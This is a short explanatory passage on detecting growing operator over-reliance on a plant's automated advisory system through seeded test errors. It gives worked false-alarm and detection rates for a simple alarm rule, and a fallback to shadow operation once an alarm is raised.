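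Even a few test sessions a year can reveal that operators are accepting more of the system's errors. Suppose six crews each face two seeded errors a year, and the plant reconsiders the system's larger role if they accept two or more of the 12. If the true acceptance rate is still 5%, this rule raises a false alarm in about 12% of years. If the rate has risen to 25%, the rule detects the rise within a year about 84% of the time. These figures assume independent trials, so the rule would be somewhat less reliable in practice. After an alarm, the plant should return the system to shadow operation or restrict its advice to low-risk actions until it has found the cause.
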